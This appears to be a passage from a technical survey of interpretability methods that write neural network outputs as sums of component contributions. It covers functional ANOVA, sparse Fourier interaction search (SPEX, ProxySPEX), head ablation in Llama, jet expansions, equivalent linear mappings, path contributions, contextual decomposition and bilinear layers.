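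Hoyt and Owen estimated the mean dimension of a small image classifier that recognises handwritten digits from 784 pixels with 98.5% accuracy. There are more than 10²³⁶ sets of pixels, but computing the mean dimension requires only 784 total indices, one per pixel. For the ten scores that enter the final softmax, the mean dimension ranged from 1.35 to 1.92 across 13 ways of sampling the pixels independently. Terms of order k or higher can account for at most (mean dimension − 1)/(k − 1) of the variance, so with a mean dimension of 1.92, interactions among 100 or more pixels account for less than 1%.

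The mean dimension was much higher after the softmax, between 2.8 and 36 when Hoyt and Owen sampled each pixel from real images of a single digit. When they sampled pixels uniformly, the estimate for the digit 1 was 4,109, although the true value can't exceed 784. That output hardly varied, so they were dividing by a variance close to zero. Circuit analysts also choose between logits and probabilities, and will probably find more interactions in the probabilities.

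Hahn, Feinauer and Borgonovo (2022), in *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks*, tracked mean dimension through the layers of small networks. It rose at the activation functions, as expected, but not at fully connected layers. For classifiers of small photographs, they estimated it at 2.97 for LeNet-5, 5.55 for DenseNet-121 and 7.91 for ResNet-101, and it increased during training. Because pixels are correlated, they used principal components as inputs, but these are only uncorrelated, not independent. Some of their averages for individual layers are as low as 0.79, below the minimum of 1, so the remaining dependence distorts the estimates. Switches don't have this problem, because the experimenter sets them independently.

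The mean dimension is a single average, so it doesn't show which components interact, whether an interaction is positive or negative, or how the variance is spread across orders. For example, a function made up entirely of pairwise interactions has mean dimension 2, but so does one with 90% of its variance in main effects and 10% in an interaction among eleven inputs. *Tensor Approximation of Advanced Metrics for Sensitivity Analysis* (2017) describes the dimension distribution, which gives the share of the variance at each order and would distinguish these two functions. Computing it requires more than the total indices.

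### Finding a few large terms among millions

Marginal scores, which give each input one number, miss the double negative in "Her acting never fails to impress". They attribute the positive sentiment to "never" and "fails" separately, although it comes from the two words together. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) uses this example to introduce a method that searches for interactions without testing every candidate set. With 100 switches, there are about 79 million sets of up to five. The switches in the paper mask words, sentences or image patches, but the algorithm works for any switches.

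SPEX looks for the large coefficients in the Fourier expansion, the version of functional ANOVA in which each switch is on half the time. Suppose a function of four switches has one large coefficient, 5, on an unknown set. As before, write sᵢ = +1 for on and −1 for off. The search then goes as follows:

1. Tie the switches to two master signs, m₁ and m₂, by setting s₁ = m₁, s₂ = m₂, s₃ = m₁m₂ and s₄ = m₁. The master signs have only four settings, so four runs cover them all.
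2. Take the Fourier transform of the four outputs. The reading for m₁m₂ collects the coefficients of every set whose signs multiply to m₁m₂, namely {3}, {1, 2}, {2, 4} and {1, 3, 4}. A reading of 5 means that the large coefficient belongs to one of these.
3. Repeat the four runs with switch 1 reversed each time. This changes the sign of the coefficient of any set that contains 1. The reading is still 5, which leaves {3} and {2, 4}.
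4. Repeat them with switch 3 reversed. The reading is again 5, so the set is {2, 4}.

This took 12 runs instead of 16, and the saving is much larger with more switches. Kang and colleagues use eight master signs, which give 256 settings, and assign the switches to them at random. They choose the reversals from an error-correcting code so that they can identify a set of up to five switches even if small coefficients disturb some of the readings. They repeat the procedure with three different random assignments. Two large coefficients that fall into the same reading under one assignment usually separate under another, and the algorithm can subtract the coefficients it has identified and try again.

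The method needs about 3 × 2⁸ × 5 × log n runs for n switches, or roughly 20,000 runs for 100 switches according to Butler and colleagues. It depends on sparsity, because if thousands of coefficients are large, nearly every reading mixes several of them and the search fails.

An earlier algorithm searched for Möbius terms in a similar way, but Kang and colleagues report that it failed in practice because the Möbius basis amplifies noise. A Möbius term of order k adds and subtracts 2ᵏ outputs, so if their errors are independent, the term's error variance is 2ᵏ times that of a single output, or 32 times at order five. A Fourier coefficient averages over all the sampled outputs, so the errors tend to cancel.

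In one case study, the recovered terms helped explain a model's errors. Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem with an obvious correct answer, which the model got right only 8% of the time. Marginal scores attributed the failures to the word "trolley", but replacing it with a synonym hardly helped. SPEX found an interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Replacing all four with synonyms almost eliminated the failures.

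### Fitting trees to the outputs

ProxySPEX, by the same group, needs about a tenth as many runs. It relies on another regularity that Butler and colleagues observed in language models with masked inputs. If a set of inputs has one of the largest coefficients, the sets formed by removing one input usually do too. On a sentiment task and an image captioning task, this held for more than 80% of those smaller sets.

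The method runs the model on random masks and fits gradient-boosted decision trees to the outputs. Trees suit this structure because each split adds one input to the previous ones. The algorithm then computes the Fourier coefficients from the trees, without running the language model again. At each split, it takes half the sum and half the difference of the two branches.

In the running example, the tree has four leaves. With the first block off, the output is 1 or 2, depending on the second block, so half the sum is 1.5 and half the difference is 0.5. With the first block on, the output is 2 or 6, so half the sum is 4 and half the difference is 2. Applying the same step to the first block turns 1.5 and 4 into 2.75 and 1.25, and 0.5 and 2 into 1.25 and 0.75. These are the constant, the two main effects and the interaction at p = 1/2, as calculated earlier.

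The last step keeps only the largest coefficients. About 200 were enough to match the accuracy of the complete fitted trees on the sentiment and captioning tasks.

Trees do less well when a large interaction has no large subsets. Butler and colleagues confirmed this with a synthetic function made of ten random five-input interactions. In three-way XOR, for example, splitting on one or two inputs doesn't reduce the error at all, so a procedure that picks the best next split has no basis for choosing one.

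### Interactions among Llama's heads

Butler and colleagues used ProxySPEX for the experiment on Llama's attention heads discussed earlier. They studied three groups of 96 heads, from layers 1–3, 14–16 and 30–32. They tested 5,000 random subsets of each group on 120 history questions, which took about two and a half hours per group. They then used the fitted function to choose which heads to keep, and tested the pruned model on the remaining 111 questions.

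Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with the best of 5,000 random subsets and with LASSO, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero and has no interaction terms here. ProxySPEX gave the most accurate pruned models at every level of pruning they report, and they add that pruning could improve on the original model. The test had 111 questions, so each is worth almost a percentage point and small differences between methods mean little.

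The ablation method could have inflated the share of the heads' contribution that comes from interactions within a layer, which grew with depth and made up most of the contribution in deeper layers. After setting some heads to zero, Butler and colleagues compensated by scaling up the layer's remaining head outputs by the inverse of the fraction of heads retained. This rescaling can produce an interaction even when the heads' own outputs simply add. Suppose a layer has two heads that write a and b. Together they write a + b, but after rescaling, the first alone writes 2a and the second alone writes 2b. If the layer writes nothing with both off, the interaction is −(a + b). The effect is smaller with 32 heads per layer, and since the rescaling applies to every layer, it can't by itself explain why interactions grow with depth.

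The three groups together contain 13,680 pairs of heads, under 3% of the pairs in the model. An interaction between a head in layer 2 and one in layer 15 can't appear in any of the three fits.

### Searching all 1,024 heads

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, can search the whole model at once because they don't estimate interactions between heads. They ablate a random 1% to 5% of the heads in each run, record the model's accuracy on a task, and use LASSO to estimate one coefficient per head, which leaves interactions in the error term. If only k of N heads matter and their effects are additive, compressed sensing theory suggests that on the order of k log(N/k) runs are enough.

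They judged the method by removing the five heads it ranked highest. On the GSM8K maths problems, where Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was 78.5%, the results were:

| Method | Runs | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated search for the most damaging head | 5,120 | −55.4 |
| Each head ablated once | 1,024 | −47.9 |
| Compressed sensing, balanced masks | 100 | −48.4 |

Balanced masks ablate every head about equally often. With 100 runs, the loss averaged 40.6 points over three random seeds, while average accuracy on four general benchmarks fell by only 1 point. Most of the loss came from two heads, in layers 15 and 16, which earlier research had linked to arithmetic. The rest of the ranking was less reliable. Only a third of the top five heads matched the ranking from ablating each head once with 100 runs, and about half did with 300.

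Bair and colleagues also compared their method with ProxySPEX. Removing the top five heads lowered performance by 41.1 points when their method chose the heads using 300 runs, and by 41.9 points when ProxySPEX chose them using 500. They conclude that modelling interactions is unnecessary for this purpose. ProxySPEX had only a tenth of its original number of runs, but its search was also restricted to layers 14–16, which contain the two dominant heads. The comparison tests only one list of five heads from each method, so it can't show whether either method predicts the effect of removing other combinations of heads.

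Bair and colleagues' own results clearly depart from additivity. Ablating one head in layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B lowered average maths accuracy by 81.3 points, and ablating another in the same layer lowered it by 81.2. Accuracy can't fall by more than 100 points, so the interaction between the two heads must offset at least 62.5 of the combined 162.5. They call such heads universal, because removing them damages many tasks, and filter them out of the results for specific tasks. The effects of the maths heads aren't neatly additive either. In one run of the method, removing the top-ranked head lowered accuracy by 28.1 points, and removing the next four in turn lowered it by a further 2.6, 3.1, 5.8 and 8.8. If the effects were additive and the ranking correct, each drop would be no larger than the one before.

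Additivity is still a better assumption here than in the ProxySPEX experiment, because Bair and colleagues keep 95% to 99% of the heads on, while ProxySPEX keeps half. In the running example, the interaction's share of the variance falls from 15% at p = 1/2 to 3% at p = 0.9. The two groups therefore seem to disagree about whether interactions matter partly because they removed different amounts of the model.

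Other work on choosing groups of heads suggests that interactions matter more in larger models. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026) found that selecting heads jointly worked better than selecting them by their individual scores, and that the gap widened as models grew. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam et al. conclude from the Llama 3 models that a head's role depends on its interactions with other heads, and that a model contains several small sets of heads, each sufficient for a task.

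*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that heads have overlapping effects in models with up to 1,024 heads. Ablating the five heads most clearly identified as induction heads removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the measured ability, depending on the model. In the four models where those five mattered on their own, the effect of ablating them plus the effect of ablating the rest of a larger group was well over the effect of ablating the whole group, so a first-order sum would count the overlap twice.

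### What a truncated sum leaves out

A sum with 200 terms, or with one term per head, no longer equals the model's output. The usual measure of the gap is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the variance of the output. An R² of 0.9 means 10% of the variance is missing. If the included terms are exact, that 10% is the combined Sobol index of the omitted terms. Errors in estimating the included terms also contribute to the gap.

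This average covers all the settings in the test distribution, and the intact model is only one of them. For example, a function might output 1 if the first switch is on, and add another 1 if the other twenty are all on. With random switches at p = 1/2, the second condition holds about once in a million settings. A sum that keeps only the first switch has an R² above 0.99999, but it predicts 1 instead of 2 for the intact model. An analyst explaining the intact model should therefore also check the truncated sum at that setting.

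An analyst could restore exactness by adding everything missing as one remainder term, but this would not show which interactions the remainder belongs to. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) presents ProxySHAP, a method that tries to distribute the remainder among them. ProxySPEX returns the interactions of the fitted trees, which may differ from the model's. ProxySHAP calculates the trees' interactions exactly, then uses the same sample to estimate the interactions of the residual, the difference between the model and the trees. The result would be exact if the sample included all 2ⁿ settings.

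The correction works best for low orders. For Shapley interactions up to order k, the bound on the correction's variance grows as nᵏ⁻¹ divided by the number of runs. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction for fewer than 30 inputs, or when the number of runs is much larger than nᵏ⁻¹. For Llama's 1,024 heads, the second condition requires far more than 1,024 runs for pairs and far more than a million for triples. Even for triples within a single group of 96 heads, it requires far more than 9,216 runs, and Butler and colleagues used 5,000.

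Without the correction, ProxySHAP scales to more than 1,000 inputs. It also avoids a computation in ProxySPEX that grows exponentially with tree depth. Across 54 datasets, it had lower error than ProxySPEX, often by orders of magnitude. The inputs in those tests were things such as table columns, words and image patches, so the results don't establish how well it would recover interactions among a transformer's own blocks. Thies and colleagues computed exact answers by brute force only for up to 25 inputs, close to the limit for layers given above.

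### Low order in one basis, high order in another

All these shortcuts assume that a few low-order terms account for most of the output. But Kim and Lim found that Möbius terms among six adjacent layers were often larger than those among two. The assumption and this finding can both be true, because a Möbius term and a Fourier coefficient of the same order measure different things.

Take an output that is 1 if six layers are all on and 0 otherwise. It has a single Möbius term, of order six. Substituting zᵢ = (1 + sᵢ)/2 for each switch turns this term into 64 Fourier coefficients of 1/64 each, one for every subset of the six layers. The variance then splits by order as follows:

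| Order | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the variance | 9.5% | 23.8% | 31.7% | 23.8% | 9.5% | 1.6% |

Almost two thirds of the variance is at order three or below, and order six has the smallest share. The coefficients also satisfy the condition that ProxySPEX relies on, because every subset of a term with a large coefficient has an equally large one. The same pattern in language models could therefore partly reflect high-order Möbius terms, expanded around the point where half the inputs are off.

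The same conversion applies to Kim and Lim's measurements. Within a window of k layers, the highest-order Fourier coefficient is the highest-order Möbius term divided by 2ᵏ. In Pythia-6.9B, the average length of that Möbius term was 0.54 times the length of the last layer's write in two-layer windows and 1.40 times in six-layer windows. Dividing by 4 and 64 gives 0.14 and 0.02, so the terms grow with order in the Möbius basis but shrink in the Fourier basis.

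The size of the interactions also depends on the choice of components. If one switch controls a whole layer, the Möbius term for a set of layers is the sum of all the finer terms that involve at least one component from each of those layers and none from any other. Millions of tiny interactions among heads and MLP blocks can therefore add up to a large six-layer term, which a search for a few large interactions among heads would miss. Kim and Lim also measured the length of a vector in the residual stream, whereas Butler and colleagues measured accuracy, which most changes in the stream may not affect.

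These results do not prove that a transformer's blocks have a sparse, low-order expansion at p = 1/2. The best evidence for sparsity comes from masking words and image patches, and the pruning experiment only indirectly tests whether the terms fitted for heads are useful. A direct test is feasible for a window of six layers, because the same 64 runs determine every Möbius term and every Fourier coefficient.

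## How do other ways of writing the output as a sum compare?

Measuring interactions with switches takes many runs. Other methods write the output as a sum using a single run, a series of gradients or the weights alone, but they must still account for the distributivity error, and each method below does so differently. In the running example (x = 1, g₁(h) = h, g₂(h) = h²), this error is the cross term of 2 in the output of 6.

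### Taylor expansions

A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a base point by a polynomial built from its derivatives there. Cutting it off after the k-th derivative gives the order-k jet. *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses jets to separate the paths through a network. When a block receives a sum of vectors, the method expands the block around each vector separately, evaluates every expansion at the full sum, and averages the results with weights that add up to one. Each weighted expansion becomes a path term, and the difference between the block's output and the sum of these terms is kept as an explicit remainder. Repeating this at every block gives up to 2ᴸ paths for L blocks.

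For the second block of the running example, the two base points are x and g₁(x), both equal to 1. With equal weights, the results are:

| Order of the jet | Term centred on x | Term centred on g₁(x) | Remainder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

At order 0, the terms are those of the faulty path expansion, scaled down by the weights, and the error appears as an explicit remainder. At order 2, the remainder is zero, but each polynomial equals the full square (x + g₁(x))², so only the weights determine the split. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would give 3.6 and 0.4, also with no remainder. The term centred on x is therefore not what the block would output given x alone.

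The remainder need not vanish as the order rises, and Chen, Xu and colleagues present their method as a way to rewrite a computation rather than approximate it. They prove that order 1 is exact for networks whose only nonlinearity is ReLU, if the analyst chooses the right weights. For the ReLU neuron that receives 3 and −2, the expansion around 3 gives 3 − 2 = 1 and the expansion around −2 gives 0, so all the weight must go to the first. If the neuron received 2 and −3, all the weight would have to go to the second. Choosing the weights requires knowing the sign of the sum, which depends on both parts.

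The main attraction of jets is that an analyst can study the path functions without prompts, by evaluating a short path on every token in the vocabulary and tabulating which next tokens it promotes. For nine MLP blocks in OLMo-7B and Llama-2-7B, such tables suggested roles such as adding "-ing" to a word. Removing each block lowered the corresponding logits by 0.58 to 14.61. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often a table predicts the effect of removing a block.

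The tables also gave a plausible diagnosis of a fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B for chat lowered its score on ToxiGen, a test for toxic output, from 21.25 to 0, but barely changed the total weight on toxic word pairs, which went from 0.03445 to 0.03377. Consistent with this, the hardest prompts in another test still produced toxic text 84% of the time, compared with 88% before fine-tuning.

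Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, expand every block around the same input and keep the interactions separate. They multiply each block by a constant λ and show that the stream after n blocks is

z + λ Σᵢ Fᵢ(z) + λ² Σ_{i<j} F′ⱼ(z)Fᵢ(z) + O(λ³),

where z is the encoded input, Fᵢ is block i and F′ⱼ is the derivative of block j. The second-order term measures how much the write of block i changes the write of block j, if block j responds linearly.

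In the running example, the full series is 1 + 2λ + 2λ² + λ³, which equals 6 at λ = 1. The last two terms add up to the Möbius interaction of 3, with 2 from the slope of the second block and 1 from its curvature. More generally, if the series converges, the Möbius term for a set of blocks is the sum of all the series terms that involve exactly those blocks. The series therefore gives a formula for the interaction in terms of the blocks' derivatives, which the Möbius term alone does not.

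Dherin and Munn wanted to explain why very deep networks are hard to train without normalisation. The number of terms grows roughly as 2ⁿ, so the output can explode unless λ is small. In a standard transformer λ is 1, so the theorem does not guarantee that the omitted terms are small. The series can also fail for ReLU. If a ReLU neuron receives 3 from the input and −5 from an earlier block, the expansion gives 3 − 5 = −2, while the true output is 0. All higher derivatives at 3 are zero, so no later term corrects the error.

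### Freezing what the model selects

Freezing one factor of h² at 2, as before, gives the linear map 2h and an exact sum over paths. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) applies this idea to complete language models. Many open models have no bias terms, and each of their operations has the form A(h)h, where the matrix A(h) depends on the input h. Golden freezes A(h) at its value for one prompt. This means freezing the softmax weights in attention, the divisor in normalisation, and the sigmoid in the activation function Swish, which multiplies h by a sigmoid of h.

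The model is then linear, and its output vector is the sum of the input token embeddings, each multiplied by its own matrix. In Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, this sum reproduced the output with a relative error below 10⁻¹³. Ordinary gradients, computed without the freezing, did not reproduce it. The calculation took about 10 seconds for eight tokens in Llama 3.2 3B and 20 seconds in Qwen 3 14B.

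The small error confirms the algebra, but it doesn't show that the matrices predict how the model would respond to a change. Golden states that they hold only at the exact input, not at nearby inputs. In the running example, the frozen map 2h is correct at h = 2, but at h = 4 it gives 8 instead of 16.

There can also be more than one way to freeze the same operation. Suppose an operation multiplies two factors, and one component sets the first to 2 while another sets the second to 3. Freezing the first factor credits the whole product of 6 to the second component, and freezing the second credits it to the first. Both are exact, so the credit depends on a convention about which factor to freeze. The MLP blocks of many current models contain such products.

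*A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) points out a circularity that applies to these methods. For an ordinary activation function σ, the factor to freeze is σ(h)/h, and the only general way to find it is to compute σ(h), which is the step the analyst wanted to explain.

*TensorLens* (Atad, Zimerman and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of freezing to represent a whole transformer as one large table, with an entry for each pair of an input token's coordinate and an output position's coordinate. It then condenses the table to one number per pair of tokens. Leaving biases aside, the input tokens' contributions to a logit sum exactly to that logit.

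Neither approach explains why the model attended where it did, and the frozen patterns of Elhage and colleagues do not either. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) introduces UNPACK, which also records the selections from one run but traces credit through them. It works backwards from a logit. At each attention head, it divides the credit among the source positions and then equally among the head's queries, keys and values. Each third goes to the earlier components in proportion to their contributions. In an MLP, each neuron passes credit to the components that contributed to its input.

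Proportional shares become unstable when contributions cancel. If a neuron receives 3 and −2, its total is 1, so the shares would be 300% and −200%, and they could grow very large when this is repeated over many layers. UNPACK therefore always divides by at least 80% of the sum of absolute values, which is 0.8 × 5 = 4 in this example. The shares become 75% and −50%, so only a quarter of the credit is passed on. The sum is therefore no longer exact where contributions cancel heavily.

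UNPACK also gives an interaction score, which measures how strongly one component feeds a later one and is not an interaction in the functional ANOVA sense. If the later component is an attention head, the score is how much the earlier component's write makes the head's attention scores vary across positions. If it is an MLP, the score is the length of the write after multiplication by the MLP's first weight matrix.

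To test these scores, Chen, Plaat and van Stein subtracted a component's write from the inputs of later attention blocks, or of later MLPs, and measured the increase in perplexity. In Pythia models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the average rank correlation within layers between the scores and this increase was 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for MLPs. Each layer's correlation uses only five components, chosen to cover a wide range of scores, which makes a clear ranking easier to obtain. A long write will also tend to have a high score and a large effect when removed, so length may explain part of the correlation.

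The credit assigned to paths matched the indirect object circuit well. UNPACK ranked the S-inhibition heads first among inputs to the name movers' queries, as Wang and colleagues had found by patching, but only tenth among inputs to their keys. These rankings exclude layer 0, whose components received high credit whether or not the prompt contained the task. Chen, Plaat and van Stein conclude that credit and causal effect can differ, and that telling them apart required matched prompts without the task.

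### Integrating gradients from a baseline

Gradients sum exactly over paths, but they describe only small changes. Liu, Faragalla and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, add up these small changes along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x. The contribution of a path is

C = ∫₀¹ (∂A_L/∂A_{L−1}) ⋯ (∂A₁/∂A₀)(∂A₀/∂α) dα,

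where A_ℓ is the activation of the path's unit in layer ℓ, and α moves the input from x′ at 0 to x at 1. By the chain rule, the products for all the paths sum to the derivative of the output at each α. Integrating that derivative gives the total change, so the contributions sum exactly to f(x) − f(x′).

In the running example with a baseline of 0, the second block receives 2α and has slope 4α, so the two paths through it contribute 2 each. The other two paths contribute 1 each. Freezing gives the same split, with the cross term shared equally.

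The toy example of Liu and colleagues shows the sharing more clearly. A network computes d = a + b − ab, where a hidden unit c computes the product ab. With a baseline of 0, its four paths have these values:

| Path | Contribution | Effect of removing only this path | Effect of keeping only this path |
|---|---|---|---|
| a → d | a | a | a |
| a → c → d | −ab/2 | −ab | 0 |
| b → c → d | −ab/2 | −ab | 0 |
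| b → d | b | b | b |
| Sum | a + b − ab | a + b − 2ab | a + b |

Removing paths one at a time counts the product twice, and keeping only one path at a time leaves it out. The contributions count it once by giving half to each of the two paths through c, as Shapley values do. Contributions and Shapley values may differ in other networks. If each of the four paths could be switched on or off, the Möbius terms would be a and b for the direct paths, 0 for each path through c alone, and −ab for the pair of paths through c.

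Because a network has so many paths, Liu and colleagues search for the largest contributions without computing them all. Their algorithm builds paths one unit at a time from the input, always extending the partial path with the highest upper bound on the contribution of any completion. When a complete path's exact contribution is at least as large as every remaining bound, no unexplored path can contribute more. In an MLP with 12 layers of 128 neurons, the algorithm found the 100,000 strongest of about 1.5 × 10²⁸ paths in 11 minutes on a laptop.

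Similar speed is not guaranteed in larger networks. For GPT-2 small, one table of derivatives between two layers would take 2.5 terabytes, and grouping neurons into attention heads makes tight bounds harder to find. The strongest paths may also be too numerous for a short explanation. In a three-layer network with over a billion paths, fewer than 0.1% of them accounted for half of the output, but 0.1% is about 1.6 million paths.

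Liu and colleagues also applied their formula to ViT-B/16, a transformer that classifies images. They chose two blocks (each with attention and an MLP) and grouped the paths by which of the 12 attention heads, if any, they used in each block. For 50 images of pill bottles and the heads in blocks 3 and 9, most of the output came from paths that used a head in one block and bypassed the heads in the other. Paths through a head in both blocks made smaller contributions, some positive and some negative, and the main patterns among them changed sign from image to image. With 512 steps along the line, the numerical error was 0.2% of the change in output. The split differs for other pairs of blocks. For blocks 1 and 10, nearly all of the output came from paths that bypassed the heads in both.

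The contributions agreed closely with the effects of interventions in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. For the 100 strongest paths through one neuron, Liu and colleagues measured the effect of patching each path in 3,001 contexts, which differed in which other paths were also patched. A path's contribution was usually near the middle of its measured effects. Changing the baseline from black to grey, white or the average image generally left more than 80% of the top paths unchanged. On a few images, however, the change flipped nearly all the contributions' signs, because the neuron's activation lay between its values for the two baselines.

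### Relevant and irrelevant parts

Contextual decomposition tracks one part of the activations at a time by writing each activation as β + γ, where β is the relevant part and γ the irrelevant part. After each operation, terms that depend only on β count as relevant, and all others, including every cross term, count as irrelevant. Murdoch and colleagues introduced the method for recurrent networks in 2018, and *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) extended it to transformers.

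If the first block's write is the relevant part in the running example, the second block receives β = 1 and γ = 1. It writes 4, of which 1 is relevant and 3 is irrelevant. Adding the first block's own write makes the relevant total 2 and the irrelevant total 4, which sum to 6. If the analyst instead treats x as the relevant part of the second block's input, the relevant total is also 2. Each split is exact, but the two relevant totals add up to only 4, as in the faulty path expansion, because both splits put the cross term in the irrelevant part.

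Assigning the cross term to the relevant part instead would make 3 of the second block's write relevant, which equals the Möbius interaction. The choice of rule changes the answer by exactly the distributivity error. Hsu and colleagues handle bias terms separately, dividing each bias in proportion to the sizes of the two parts.

The method scores an attention head by treating its average output as irrelevant and the deviation from that average as relevant, then carrying both forward to the output or to heads already in the circuit. Researchers had already found circuits by hand for three tasks, including indirect object identification. Measured against those circuits, the method's area under the ROC curve averaged 97%, meaning that a head in the known circuit would almost always rank above one outside it. The search took seconds, compared with hours for an established method based on patching.

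Keeping only the selected heads could reproduce the full model's performance on all three tasks. At equal size, though, the circuits found by hand did better. The relevance scores also leave out signs, so they can't show whether one head supports or opposes another.

### Layers that multiply out exactly

All the methods so far have to work around nonlinearities that an existing model already has. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) contrasts TensorLens, which rewrites an existing model, with bilinear layers, which build a simpler structure into the model itself. A bilinear layer multiplies two linear functions of its input, coordinate by coordinate:

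g(h) = (W₁h) ⊙ (W₂h).

For an input a + b, this gives

g(a + b) = g(a) + g(b) + (W₁a) ⊙ (W₂b) + (W₁b) ⊙ (W₂a).

The formula holds for every input, and its last two terms are the distributivity error. The second block of the running example is a bilinear layer with one coordinate, so its write splits into 1 from x, 1 from g₁(x) and 2 from the pair.

Sharkey used this property to extend the path expansion of Elhage and colleagues to a one-layer transformer with a bilinear MLP. With 12 heads, there are 13 direct terms and 13² = 169 terms through the MLP, one for each ordered pair of sources. The attention patterns still come from a softmax, so the expansion treats them as given. In deeper models, there are too many terms to manage. Even without attention, each bilinear layer can double the degree of the polynomial, so 32 layers could reach a degree of about four billion.

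*Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms et al., 2024) simplifies a single layer by changing the coordinates. It writes the layer's output along any chosen direction as Σᵢ λᵢ(vᵢ·h)², where the vectors vᵢ are mutually perpendicular. No term combines two of these vectors' directions. For example, the interaction 2x₁x₂ becomes half of (x₁ + x₂)² minus half of (x₁ − x₂)². Whether a layer contains an interaction therefore depends on the coordinates, and a circuit analyst who wants to credit particular blocks can't choose those coordinates freely.

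In small image classifiers, a handful of these directions per class was enough to keep accuracy within about 0.01%. Pearce and colleagues used them to construct images that fooled the classifier, which shows that the directions affect its decisions. In a language model, they found a small circuit that reverses the sentiment of the next word after "not".

The drawback is that someone has to train the model this way. In Pearce and colleagues' experiments, bilinear layers did as well as the usual gated layers for the same training time and slightly worse for the same amount of data. Work on replacing the softmax as well is less advanced. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) uses a language model with bilinear attention, but the model has only two layers and no MLP blocks.

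### Side by side with functional ANOVA

Setting the first block's write to zero in the running example lowers the output by 4. The Möbius terms that involve this block add up to 4, and so do the corresponding terms of the bilinear expansion and of the full series of Dherin and Munn. With frozen factors or integrated gradients, the paths through the block add up to 3, because these methods assign half of the cross term to the path from x straight to the second block. First-order jets with equal weights give 2.5, and contextual decomposition gives 2.

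For n blocks, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Exact? | One input or many? | Baseline | Number of terms | Separate interactions? | Do the terms predict interventions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional ANOVA over switches | Yes, with all terms | One prompt or an average, with a distribution over switches | Value when off | 2ⁿ | Yes | The full sum matches every on/off setting |
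| Jet expansions | Explicit remainder | Every input as functions, or one input | None, but needs base points and weights | Up to 2ⁿ | No | Selected MLP removals |
| Dherin and Munn | Remainder | Every input, as functions | None | At least 2ⁿ in the full series | Yes | No tests on circuits |
| Golden's linear mappings | Yes, to rounding error | One input | None | One matrix per token | No | Not guaranteed away from the input |
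| UNPACK | Loses credit when parts cancel | One input | None | Grows exponentially with depth | No | Scores rank ablations well, but credit can differ from causal effect |
| Complete Path Contribution | Yes, to integration error | One input or an average | Input | Grows exponentially with depth | No, shared among paths | Close match in a small image classifier |
| Contextual decomposition | Yes, for each split | One input or an average | Mean activation | Two per component | No, all in the irrelevant part | Finds heads in known circuits |
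| Bilinear layers | Yes | Every input | None | All pairs of inputs in one layer | Yes | Fooled small image classifiers |

The last column mixes very different kinds of evidence. For functional ANOVA, the match holds by construction, so it is not evidence of predictive power. A fair comparison would give each method the same amount of compute and test how well it predicts the effects of ablations it had not used.
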